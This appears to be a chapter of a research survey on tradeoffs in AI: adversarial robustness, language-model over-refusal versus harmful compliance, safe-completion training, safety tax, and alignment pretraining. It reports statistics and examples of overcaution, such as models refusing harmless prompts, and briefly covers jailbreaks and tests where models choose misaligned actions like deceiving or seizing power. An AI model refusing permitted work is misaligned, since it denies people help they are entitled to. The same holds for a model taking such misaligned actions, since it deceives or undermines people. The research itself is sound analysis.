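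Some tradeoff remains among the best models, since the last row has higher clean accuracy than the one above it but lower robust accuracy. The ordinary model in the table is also a modest baseline. It was trained without the extra images, and the best ordinary networks exceed 99% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on the RobustBench list reaches only 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy.

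### Scaling, and attacks that change the right answer

The model with 300 million generated images comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants, and some of them depend on how realistic the generated images are. The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more images with the same computing power, was about one point more robust.

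As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero but E does not. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that accuracy with 2024 methods would have taken about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips. This is a long extrapolation from one type of network, and it doesn't establish a limit for better methods.

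To find out what made up the last 10%, they examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 images *invalid* because too few of the four raters recognized the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. If people also correctly classified every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau.

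On invalid images, the benchmark counts the answer a person would give as an error. Leaving these images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so nearly six points of its shortfall were an artifact of the benchmark. The exact number is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all of whom also wrote the study. The attacks were also aimed at this network, so the result may not apply to less robust ones, which can be fooled by changes that leave the picture recognizable.

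Invalid images also weaken both arguments for a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust. People don't classify every attacked image correctly. And if a change of 0.031 can turn a horse into a recognizable deer, then some possible picture of a deer lies within 0.031 of a picture of a horse, even though the nearest deer in the dataset is much further away. The separation between classes in the dataset therefore doesn't extend to the classes as people understand them.

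Invalid images explain only 727 of the 2,629 errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that networks are still far less robust than human vision. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photos of a class varied in about 20. A set that varies in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change to any image can move it into the set.

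Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the best networks' sets were far from the dimension of real photos. The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. The researchers sampled each set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident. If a fragile network needs only tiny alterations, the samples will stay almost as varied as the noise.

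### Robustness to a change of setting

Adversarial training can also affect how well a model performs on new kinds of data. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training photos of water birds have water in the background, so a model can learn to recognize the water instead of the bird and misclassify a duck in a forest. Earlier work found that adversarial training makes models rely more on such misleading features.

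*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that the effect can reverse. The paper analyzes linear classifiers with one reliable feature (the bird) and one misleading feature (the background). The result depends on each feature's *separability*, the distance between its two clusters of values relative to their spread. An attack that moves every feature by the same amount erases the less separable feature first, so training on attacked data tends to favor the more separable one.

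When the background matched the label only moderately often, this kind of training reduced reliance on the background across a broad range of separabilities. When the background almost always matched, training helped only if the bird was easier to classify than the background. All the experiments used artificial data, but they show that a conflict between the two kinds of robustness may appear on one dataset and not on another.

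### Defenses that only looked free

Several published defenses once seemed to provide robustness with little or no loss of accuracy because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. RobustBench lists one from 2020 with 93.8% clean accuracy, within a point of the ordinary model, and another with 91.0%. Under AutoAttack, their robust accuracies are 0.3% and 0%. The weak tests had hidden the conflict between accuracy and robustness, just as privacy tests hid a conflict when they didn't adapt their attacks to the defense.

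A fixed set of attacks can also be too weak. In 2024, another team took Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and added a filter that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same, at 93.6%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.3%, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to the filter reduced robust accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's.

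## Safety and helpfulness: refusing harmful and harmless requests

A language model can fail by answering a harmful request with unsafe content or by refusing a harmless one. In two large comparisons, models that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A third comparison found almost no relation. Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers tested and how they scored the answers.

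### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model rates how risky each request seems and refuses everything above a threshold. The ratings of harmless requests follow a normal curve. The ratings of harmful requests follow another normal curve with the same spread but a higher average. If the averages are d standard deviations apart and the threshold is t standard deviations above the harmless average, then

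over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t),

harmful compliance rate = Φ(t − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The formulas assume that the model gives unsafe content whenever it fails to refuse a harmful request.

Once a developer decides how much harmful compliance to accept, the over-refusal rate depends only on d:

| Distance between the curves (d) | Over-refusal at 5% harmful compliance | Over-refusal at 1% harmful compliance |
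|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 5% |

Moving the threshold lowers one error and raises the other. Better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests (a larger d) can lower both.

A correlation across models mixes these two effects. Three models with d = 2 and thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would have over-refusal rates of 31%, 16% and 7% and harmful compliance rates of 7%, 16% and 31%, which looks like a perfect tradeoff. If the three models instead had d = 1, 2 and 3, each with its threshold halfway between the curves, both error rates would be 31%, 16% and 7% respectively, so the safest model would also be the most helpful. Yet in all six models, moving the threshold would still lower one error rate and raise the other.

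### Three comparisons of models

XSTest (2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2's refusal to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Most newer models score well on XSTest.

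Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five milder versions. Three other models voted on which versions were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts and about 600 harmful ones. They then made a hard set by sampling about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of six well-known models had refused. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on the harmful prompts and on the hard harmless ones was 0.89.

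Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models on OR-Bench's full set and three other tests, and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. A strong tradeoff would make the correlation strongly negative, because models that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. If safety means the absence of harmful compliance, the correlation between over-refusal and safety is 0.03.

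In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts, basing many of the harmful ones on reports of real AI incidents. They favored prompts on which models disagreed. They report a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety and over-refusal, but the scores they list for 24 models give about 0.77.

| | Cui and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas | Deniz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
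| Models | 32, commercial and open | 21, all open | 24, commercial and open |
| Harmless prompts | About 1,000 that other models had refused | About 80,000 | 684 new ones |
| Safe response to a harmful prompt | A refusal | Anything without unsafe content | Anything without unsafe content |
| Correlation between safety and over-refusal | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

### Why the results differ

Cui and colleagues measure refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both numbers. They count every direct answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, even if the answer contains nothing dangerous. Five models appear in both their study and the audit, which used nearly the same harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9% of them by Cui and colleagues' count, but the audit found unsafe content in only 0.5% of its responses. For Qwen-1.5-7B, the figures were 15% and 4.3%.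 But this difference in definition can't be the whole explanation, because Deniz and colleagues also looked for unsafe content and still found a strong correlation.

The selection of hard prompts explains even less. Cui and colleagues published results for 20 models on both the hard set and the full set of 80,000 prompts. Across these models, the rank correlation is 0.96 on the hard set and 0.88 on the full set.

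But the selection distorts comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard set, but it was one of the six models whose refusals determined what went into the hard set. Models that played no part in the selection have an advantage. Models may also be right to refuse some of the hard prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of their 80,000 "harmless" prompts, or some 1,400, are actually harmful. Models probably refuse those more often than the rest, so they should make up a larger share of the hard set than of the full set.

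The choice of models matters more. Airavata, an Indian model in the audit, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe content for 12% of harmful ones. Excluding it changes the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance from −0.03 to about −0.38. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, is about −0.32 even with Airavata included. The audit's data therefore show a moderate tradeoff, but one poor model brings the standard correlation close to zero.

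Including related models can also exaggerate a pattern. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behave alike, so 24 models provide fewer than 24 independent observations. Five of the models in SSP-Bench are versions of Qwen 3.5, all very safe and prone to over-refusal. Leaving them out lowers the rank correlation from 0.77 to about 0.63.

Scoring harmful compliance adds noise. The audit used two language models as judges, and the over-refusal rates they gave the audited models correlated at 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. If the judges' errors were independent and equally large, even a perfect relation between over-refusal and harmful compliance would appear as a correlation of about 0.6. Al Hasan and Biswas checked 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and report that a human agreed with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those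 numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case, so the check doesn't show which judge is more reliable.

### Moving one model's threshold

Testing one model with and without an added instruction avoids the problem of choosing which models to include. Cui and colleagues gave several models an extra instruction to be both helpful and safe. Without it, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of harmful prompts and 13% of the hard harmless ones, which fits two curves about 1.45 standard deviations apart. With it, the model refused about 97% of the harmful prompts. If the instruction had moved only the refusal threshold, the model should have refused 67% of the hard harmless prompts, which is close to the roughly 68% it did refuse.

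The instruction evidently made GPT-3.5 Turbo more cautious without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral Large's refusals rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones, which is consistent with it getting slightly better at telling them apart. Cui and colleagues also tested defenses against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and most of these increased refusals of both kinds of prompt too.

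OpenAI's updates moved GPT-3.5 Turbo in the other direction, toward fewer refusals. Between the first 2023 version and the 2024 version, refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, while the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 5% to 38%. These figures again fit curves about 1.4 standard deviations apart. On the full set of harmless prompts, refusals fell from 35% to 0.9%, more than a change of threshold would predict, so the update probably made the model better at telling harmful from harmless prompts in easier cases.

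### Dominated models and the remaining frontier

The audit's results on OR-Bench include many models that another model dominates on these two errors:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% | No model |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.0% | No model |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.7% | Mistral-7B |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | Qwen-2.5-32B |
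| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | Qwen-2.5-32B |

The paper's results list 22 models, one more than its text mentions. Each model in this table except the first two is matched or beaten by another model on both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Llama-3-8B's high over-refusal rate was therefore not necessary for its low rate of harmful compliance. Some of its refusals protected nobody, as when it refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 9% of harmless prompts about all the groups in the test.

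On the frontier between safety and helpfulness, moving from Mistral-7B to Qwen-2.5-32B adds only about 100 refusals per 80,000 harmless prompts and removes nearly all the unsafe answers. However, a model with zero failures on 655 harmful prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%.

A safety test made up of plain requests can also hide a conflict. In the audit, Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe content for only 4.4% of harmful prompts, though the judge was another copy of the same model. On SSP-Bench, whose harmful prompts often disguise their purpose, its failure rate was 48%. Results for six of the models that Deniz and colleagues tested in spring 2026 show a longer frontier:

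| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |

None of the 24 models dominates any of the first four. From gpt-oss-120b down to Gemini 3 Flash, each model is less safe but more helpful than the one above it. The last two models are older, and other models dominate them. Claude 3.5 Haiku is about as safe as gpt-oss-120b but refuses two and a half times as many harmless prompts, and GPT-4o does worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both measures.

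The percentages are rough at best. A second judge, LlamaGuard 4, classified 96% of responses as safe on average, compared with 75% for the main judge, although the two ranked the models almost identically. Deniz and colleagues also give two safety rates for Gemma-3-27B under the main judge, 85.5% and 13.5%, without explaining the difference.

### What a safety score contains

Many leaderboards average several tests into one safety score. Deniz and colleagues compared their own results with aiXamine, a leaderboard that averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and the other two run the model's output through a filter for harmful language.

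Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The combined safety score had a τ of −0.02 with SSP-Bench, so it was no better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on SSP-Bench. The average of the seven refusal tests had a τ of 0.67, which means about 84% of pairs were in the same order. The average of the two filter tests had a τ of −0.12, and including them in the combined score canceled out the useful information from the other tests.

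Deniz and colleagues explain the negative correlation by noting that models that refuse produce little text for the filters to score. This seems incomplete to me, because a refusal contains nothing harmful and should pass a filter easily. But the cancellation occurs whatever the explanation, so it makes sense to report the two kinds of test separately.

They found a related problem in HELM Safety, another leaderboard. Its safety average includes XSTest, even though XSTest rewards models for answering harmless prompts. Among the ten models that appear in both HELM and SSP-Bench, those with higher XSTest scores tended to be less safe on SSP-Bench (τ = −0.51). Making a model more cautious could therefore raise some parts of its HELM score and lower another, and the average might barely change. Anyone who used that average to look for a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness would be using a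 measure that already combines the two.

### Beyond comply or refuse

The threshold model allows only full compliance or refusal, and refusal training teaches language models to choose between them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a failure in which OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one with blunter wording. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3's responses depended on the apparent intent of each request.

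*Safe-completion* training judges the answer instead. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer route to the same goal. With some invented scores, the rewards for a risky request might be:

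| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores prevents a model from making up for a severe violation by being very helpful. If the reward were h + s, full instructions would score 1.0, almost as much as a bare refusal at 1.1. But the last row shows that a mild violation can still increase the reward if it adds enough helpfulness, so a tradeoff between the two goals remains. How often this happens depends on how strictly the safety grader scores borderline answers.

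GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, also differs from o3 in other respects. To isolate the effect of the training method, OpenAI trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful in all three groups. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, where OpenAI thinks the harm was mostly less serious.

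Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that part of the earlier tradeoff between safety and helpfulness was an artifact of the training goal.

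The size of the gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The largest improvement was on malicious requests, where the average rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two while withholding everything the person asked for. OpenAI also measured helpfulness only among safe answers, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of responses.

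Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe, which a count of unsafe answers would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's.

### Training a model to consider the harmful reading

Another approach tries to help models distinguish harmful from harmless requests by changing how they reason before answering. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models seldom reasoned about how to carry out the harmful request, and when they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful. Kim and Kumar argue that reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made, which leaves the model poorly equipped to resolve an ambiguous request.

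On harmful prompts, their remedy rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for being helpful. Working out what the harmful reading would involve is meant to help the model better recognize when a request is innocent.

In the first version of this training, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards for harmful prompts together and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the response. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size and type that they compared, and performed about as well as an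 earlier 7-billion-parameter model.

The result suggests that small models can still reduce both errors. However, the method deliberately produces harmful text in the reasoning, so a developer who shows that reasoning to users could expose them to content left out of the final answer.

### Why dual-use requests remain a conflict

Better training can't recover information that a request doesn't contain. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests have the same wording as 10% of harmless ones. A model that refuses all of these requests has an over-refusal rate of at least 10%, and a model that answers them all has a harmful compliance rate of at least 10%. If a model refuses half the time, each rate is at least 5%. The two rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points for any model that sees only the text and must either comply or refuse. None of the three comparisons measures how large this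 overlap is among real requests.

General guidance can reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness when an honest asker mainly needs background and a dangerous one needs details, but it helps much less when both need the same details. In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the technical values and suggested asking the manufacturer or a licensed professional. Someone planning a legal display got less help from GPT-5 than from o3, because the values they needed could also help someone build a weapon.

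People disagree about such cases too. Deniz and colleagues asked two annotators to label 200 of their safety prompts. The annotators disagreed on 13, most of which were dual-use requests, such as one for a phishing email to use in "security awareness training". For eight of the 13, one annotator called the request borderline and the other called it unsafe.

Whether a model should answer a request depends on how many askers mean harm and how much the answer would help them. If one asker in 100 is malicious, answering does more good than harm only if the damage that person could do is less than 99 times the benefit to each honest asker. A model should therefore probably tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could pretend to be a shopkeeper. Helping with a biological weapon is different because one success could outweigh the benefit to a very large number of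 honest researchers.

More information about the asker could reduce the overlap between harmful and harmless requests, just as an additional feature can improve both accuracy and fairness. For example, a company could give detailed answers about pathogens only to researchers whose identity it has verified. Those researchers would give up some privacy, and anyone who couldn't prove their credentials would still get the restricted answer.

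## Safety training and general ability

Safety training can make a language model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety, such as solving an equation. Researchers call this loss the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*, and measure it by testing the same model twice:

safety tax = average score on general benchmarks before safety training − average score after it.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues mixed general text into the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to limit such losses. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension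 and question answering. Their best remedy was to merge models, for example by averaging the parameters from before and after training, but a small loss remained.

Safety training could reduce general ability in several ways. A model uses the same parameters for many skills, so a training step that makes refusals more likely can also make the model worse at algebra. Safety examples written by another model can shift the model being trained toward an unfamiliar style of reasoning. If every example shows a refusal after one sentence of thought, the model may also learn to think less about everything.

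### A large loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same ordinary model. They trained each on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the data five times. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the reasoning before each refusal is always "I should not answer this question!" The other, SafeChain, has long and varied reasoning. The results for one model, s1.1-32B, were:

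| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added. The seven-point loss from SafeChain is less certain, because accuracy here is an average over three tests, one of which (AIME, a mathematics competition) has only 30 questions. Three more wrong answers on AIME account for nearly half of the loss. Such imprecision is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

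Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Training on SafeChain lowered the LIMO model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer, as its rate of harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point on GPQA. SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspected that training on a familiar style does less damage. They also used only one learning rate and no reinforcement learning, so their search for a better method was limited.

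### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal data but restricted how training could change the model. Ordinary training can alter every number in a weight matrix W. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. With r = 1, a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries gets an update described by 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

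This tiny update made three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and kept their reasoning ability close to its original level. Accuracy fell slightly in a few comparisons, such as the largest model's coding, and rose in others. Full training was therefore a weak baseline, and much of the loss from DirectRefusal was an artifact of changing more of the model than refusals require. But the safety tests used plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether the small update resists jailbreaks.

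### Rewriting the safety examples

Xie and colleagues tested the idea that unfamiliar style causes the loss. They asked the model they were about to train to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a restatement ran too long or commented on the task, they kept the original text. They then trained s1.1-7B, which started with 57.8% reasoning accuracy and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests:

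| Safety data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, rewritten data | Share of loss removed | Safe responses, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% → 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% → 98.1% |

Rewriting may help by breaking up a formula that the model would otherwise learn to repeat, as well as by changing the style. It helped most where the data were most repetitive. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step pattern, while STAR-1 reasons through a written policy. On a 32-billion-parameter model, rewriting recovered 61% of the lost ability, but safe responses to one set of jailbreaks fell from 92% to 82%, so some of that recovery may have come at the expense of safety.

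The baseline was not well tuned. Xie and colleagues trained on both versions of the data with Huang and colleagues' settings, which look too strong. Ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise safe responses to 89%, though the model also refused many harmless requests. In a separate test, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. Another run with 600 original examples gave 29.0%, so results may vary by more than ten points between runs.

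With a memory-saving form of LoRA, training on the rewritten data produced 98.7% safe responses and 59.2% reasoning accuracy, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. Training on the original data left the rate of safe responses unchanged at 38.3%. That can't be a fair test of the original data, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman made models safe with the same dataset and a smaller update. But the rewritten data still produced a safe model without reducing its reasoning accuracy, so the 39-point loss was unnecessary, at least on these tests.

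The tests themselves add some distortion. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before safety training, half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The limit probably cut off many of its answers. If so, the accuracy figures partly reflect response length. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that automated safety judges become unreliable when fine-tuning makes a model's text incoherent.

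### Steering updates away from general skills

Another remedy changes the direction of each training step. Suppose a model has two parameters, and raising the second makes the model better at mathematics. If a safety step would change them by (3, −1), dropping the second component leaves (3, 0), which still improves safety without affecting the model's mathematical ability.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply this to models with billions of parameters. They compute the gradient g of the safety objective, along with gradients on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. The adjusted gradient is

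g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the helpfulness and truthfulness gradients. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

They gave Qwen2.5-7B two rounds of safety training, first on example refusals and then on pairs of better and worse responses. The averages over the paper's four safety tests and six general tests are:

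| Training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Averaging parameters with the original model | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| Mixing in general data | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| Projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |

Projection recovered 3.2 of the 5.1 points of lost ability while keeping safety nearly the same. Averaging parameters and mixing in general data also restored ability, but lost much of the safety gain. On Llama 3.1-8B, projection recovered 4.9 of 6.3 points and average safety stayed at 80, though refusals of toxic requests from real conversations fell from 59% to 46%.

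These plain averages are more informative than the paper's headline measure, which averages *relative* changes. On Qwen, projection raised that measure by 8.8 points, but 7.5 of them came from SimpleQA, a hard trivia test where accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%.

LoRA did badly here, although it had worked well for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who had predicted something similar. In their theory, a small update spares abilities that depend on many independent directions in the model's parameters, as reasoning seems to. They found that such an update didn't protect instruction following. Poor tuning may also have contributed, since Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a default learning rate for LoRA. They call for stronger baselines with equal computing power. In one comparison, projection took about 60% longer than ordinary training.

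*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with reinforcement learning. Its version of projection changes a safety step only when the step conflicts with reasoning, so it would leave a step of (3, 1) unchanged. On a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, average safety rose from 44% to 93%, while the average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Five other methods lost 2.0 to 5.5 points on the same model.

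Projection accounts for only part of the result. Without it, the model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a mathematics test and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on a coding test. Even with projection, the coding score was six points below the original model's. The mathematical guarantee covers only a first-order approximation of each step's effect. This approximation is accurate for very small steps, but the steps used in practice leave an error that can accumulate.

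The near-zero tax may also understate the real one. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety data, which could offset damage from the safety training. A fair baseline would be a model trained on the same problems without the safety data. Their theory defines the loss at each step against such a baseline, but their results compare the finished model with the one they started from.

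### Adding safety earlier

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to shape a model's behavior during pretraining, before it learned to follow instructions. Pretraining text includes descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents in which AI systems are tempted to do these things but behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

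In scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with added synthetic documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same further training and received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

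The average score on seven general benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but scores on some individual tests fell further. The first version lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, and the later versions lost six points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

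It isn't clear that the alignment content caused these losses. Each model took about 20,000 hours on high-end processors, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to measure random variation. They also note that the creators of the original text collection had tuned it on several of the same benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. A model trained with unrelated synthetic documents would help separate these explanations.

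### Losses that are the goal

Sometimes developers want a model to lose an ability. Tice and colleagues cite studies in which rigorous filtering of the pretraining data left models ignorant of targeted technical topics. If a developer removed cyberattack material this way and the model's score on a hacking test fell by ten points, the drop would not be a safety tax, because the developer meant to reduce that ability. A loss in another ability, such as ordinary programming, would be a safety tax.

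General benchmarks can make the deliberate removal of dangerous material look like a loss of general ability. MMLU's subjects include virology and computer security. If a developer removed dangerous material and accuracy in those two subjects fell from 80% to 30%, the average over all 57 subjects would drop by almost two points, even if the model had lost nothing elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the targeted subjects separately.

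Filtering a topic out of the training data can leave a model's other abilities mostly intact. Tice and colleagues also trained a model without most text about AI, replacing 9% of the pretraining data. Its average score for general ability was one point lower, which could be chance. But discussion of AI is probably easier to separate from other skills than hacking is from programming, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

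### When a safety test measures ability

A poor choice of tests can also make safety and ability seem to agree. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether benchmarks sold as safety tests measure anything separate from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This single number, the *capabilities score*, captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer:

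| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attack | −0.31 |
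| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

An ability benchmark that helped define the general ability score would typically correlate with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore track general ability about as closely as the ability tests do. GPQA is the clearest case, since Huang and colleagues used it to measure reasoning, while other researchers use it in work on supervising very capable AI. Plotting GPQA as "safety" against MMLU as "ability" would show that the two are positively correlated, because both mostly measure ability. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such a gain in ability as progress on safety.

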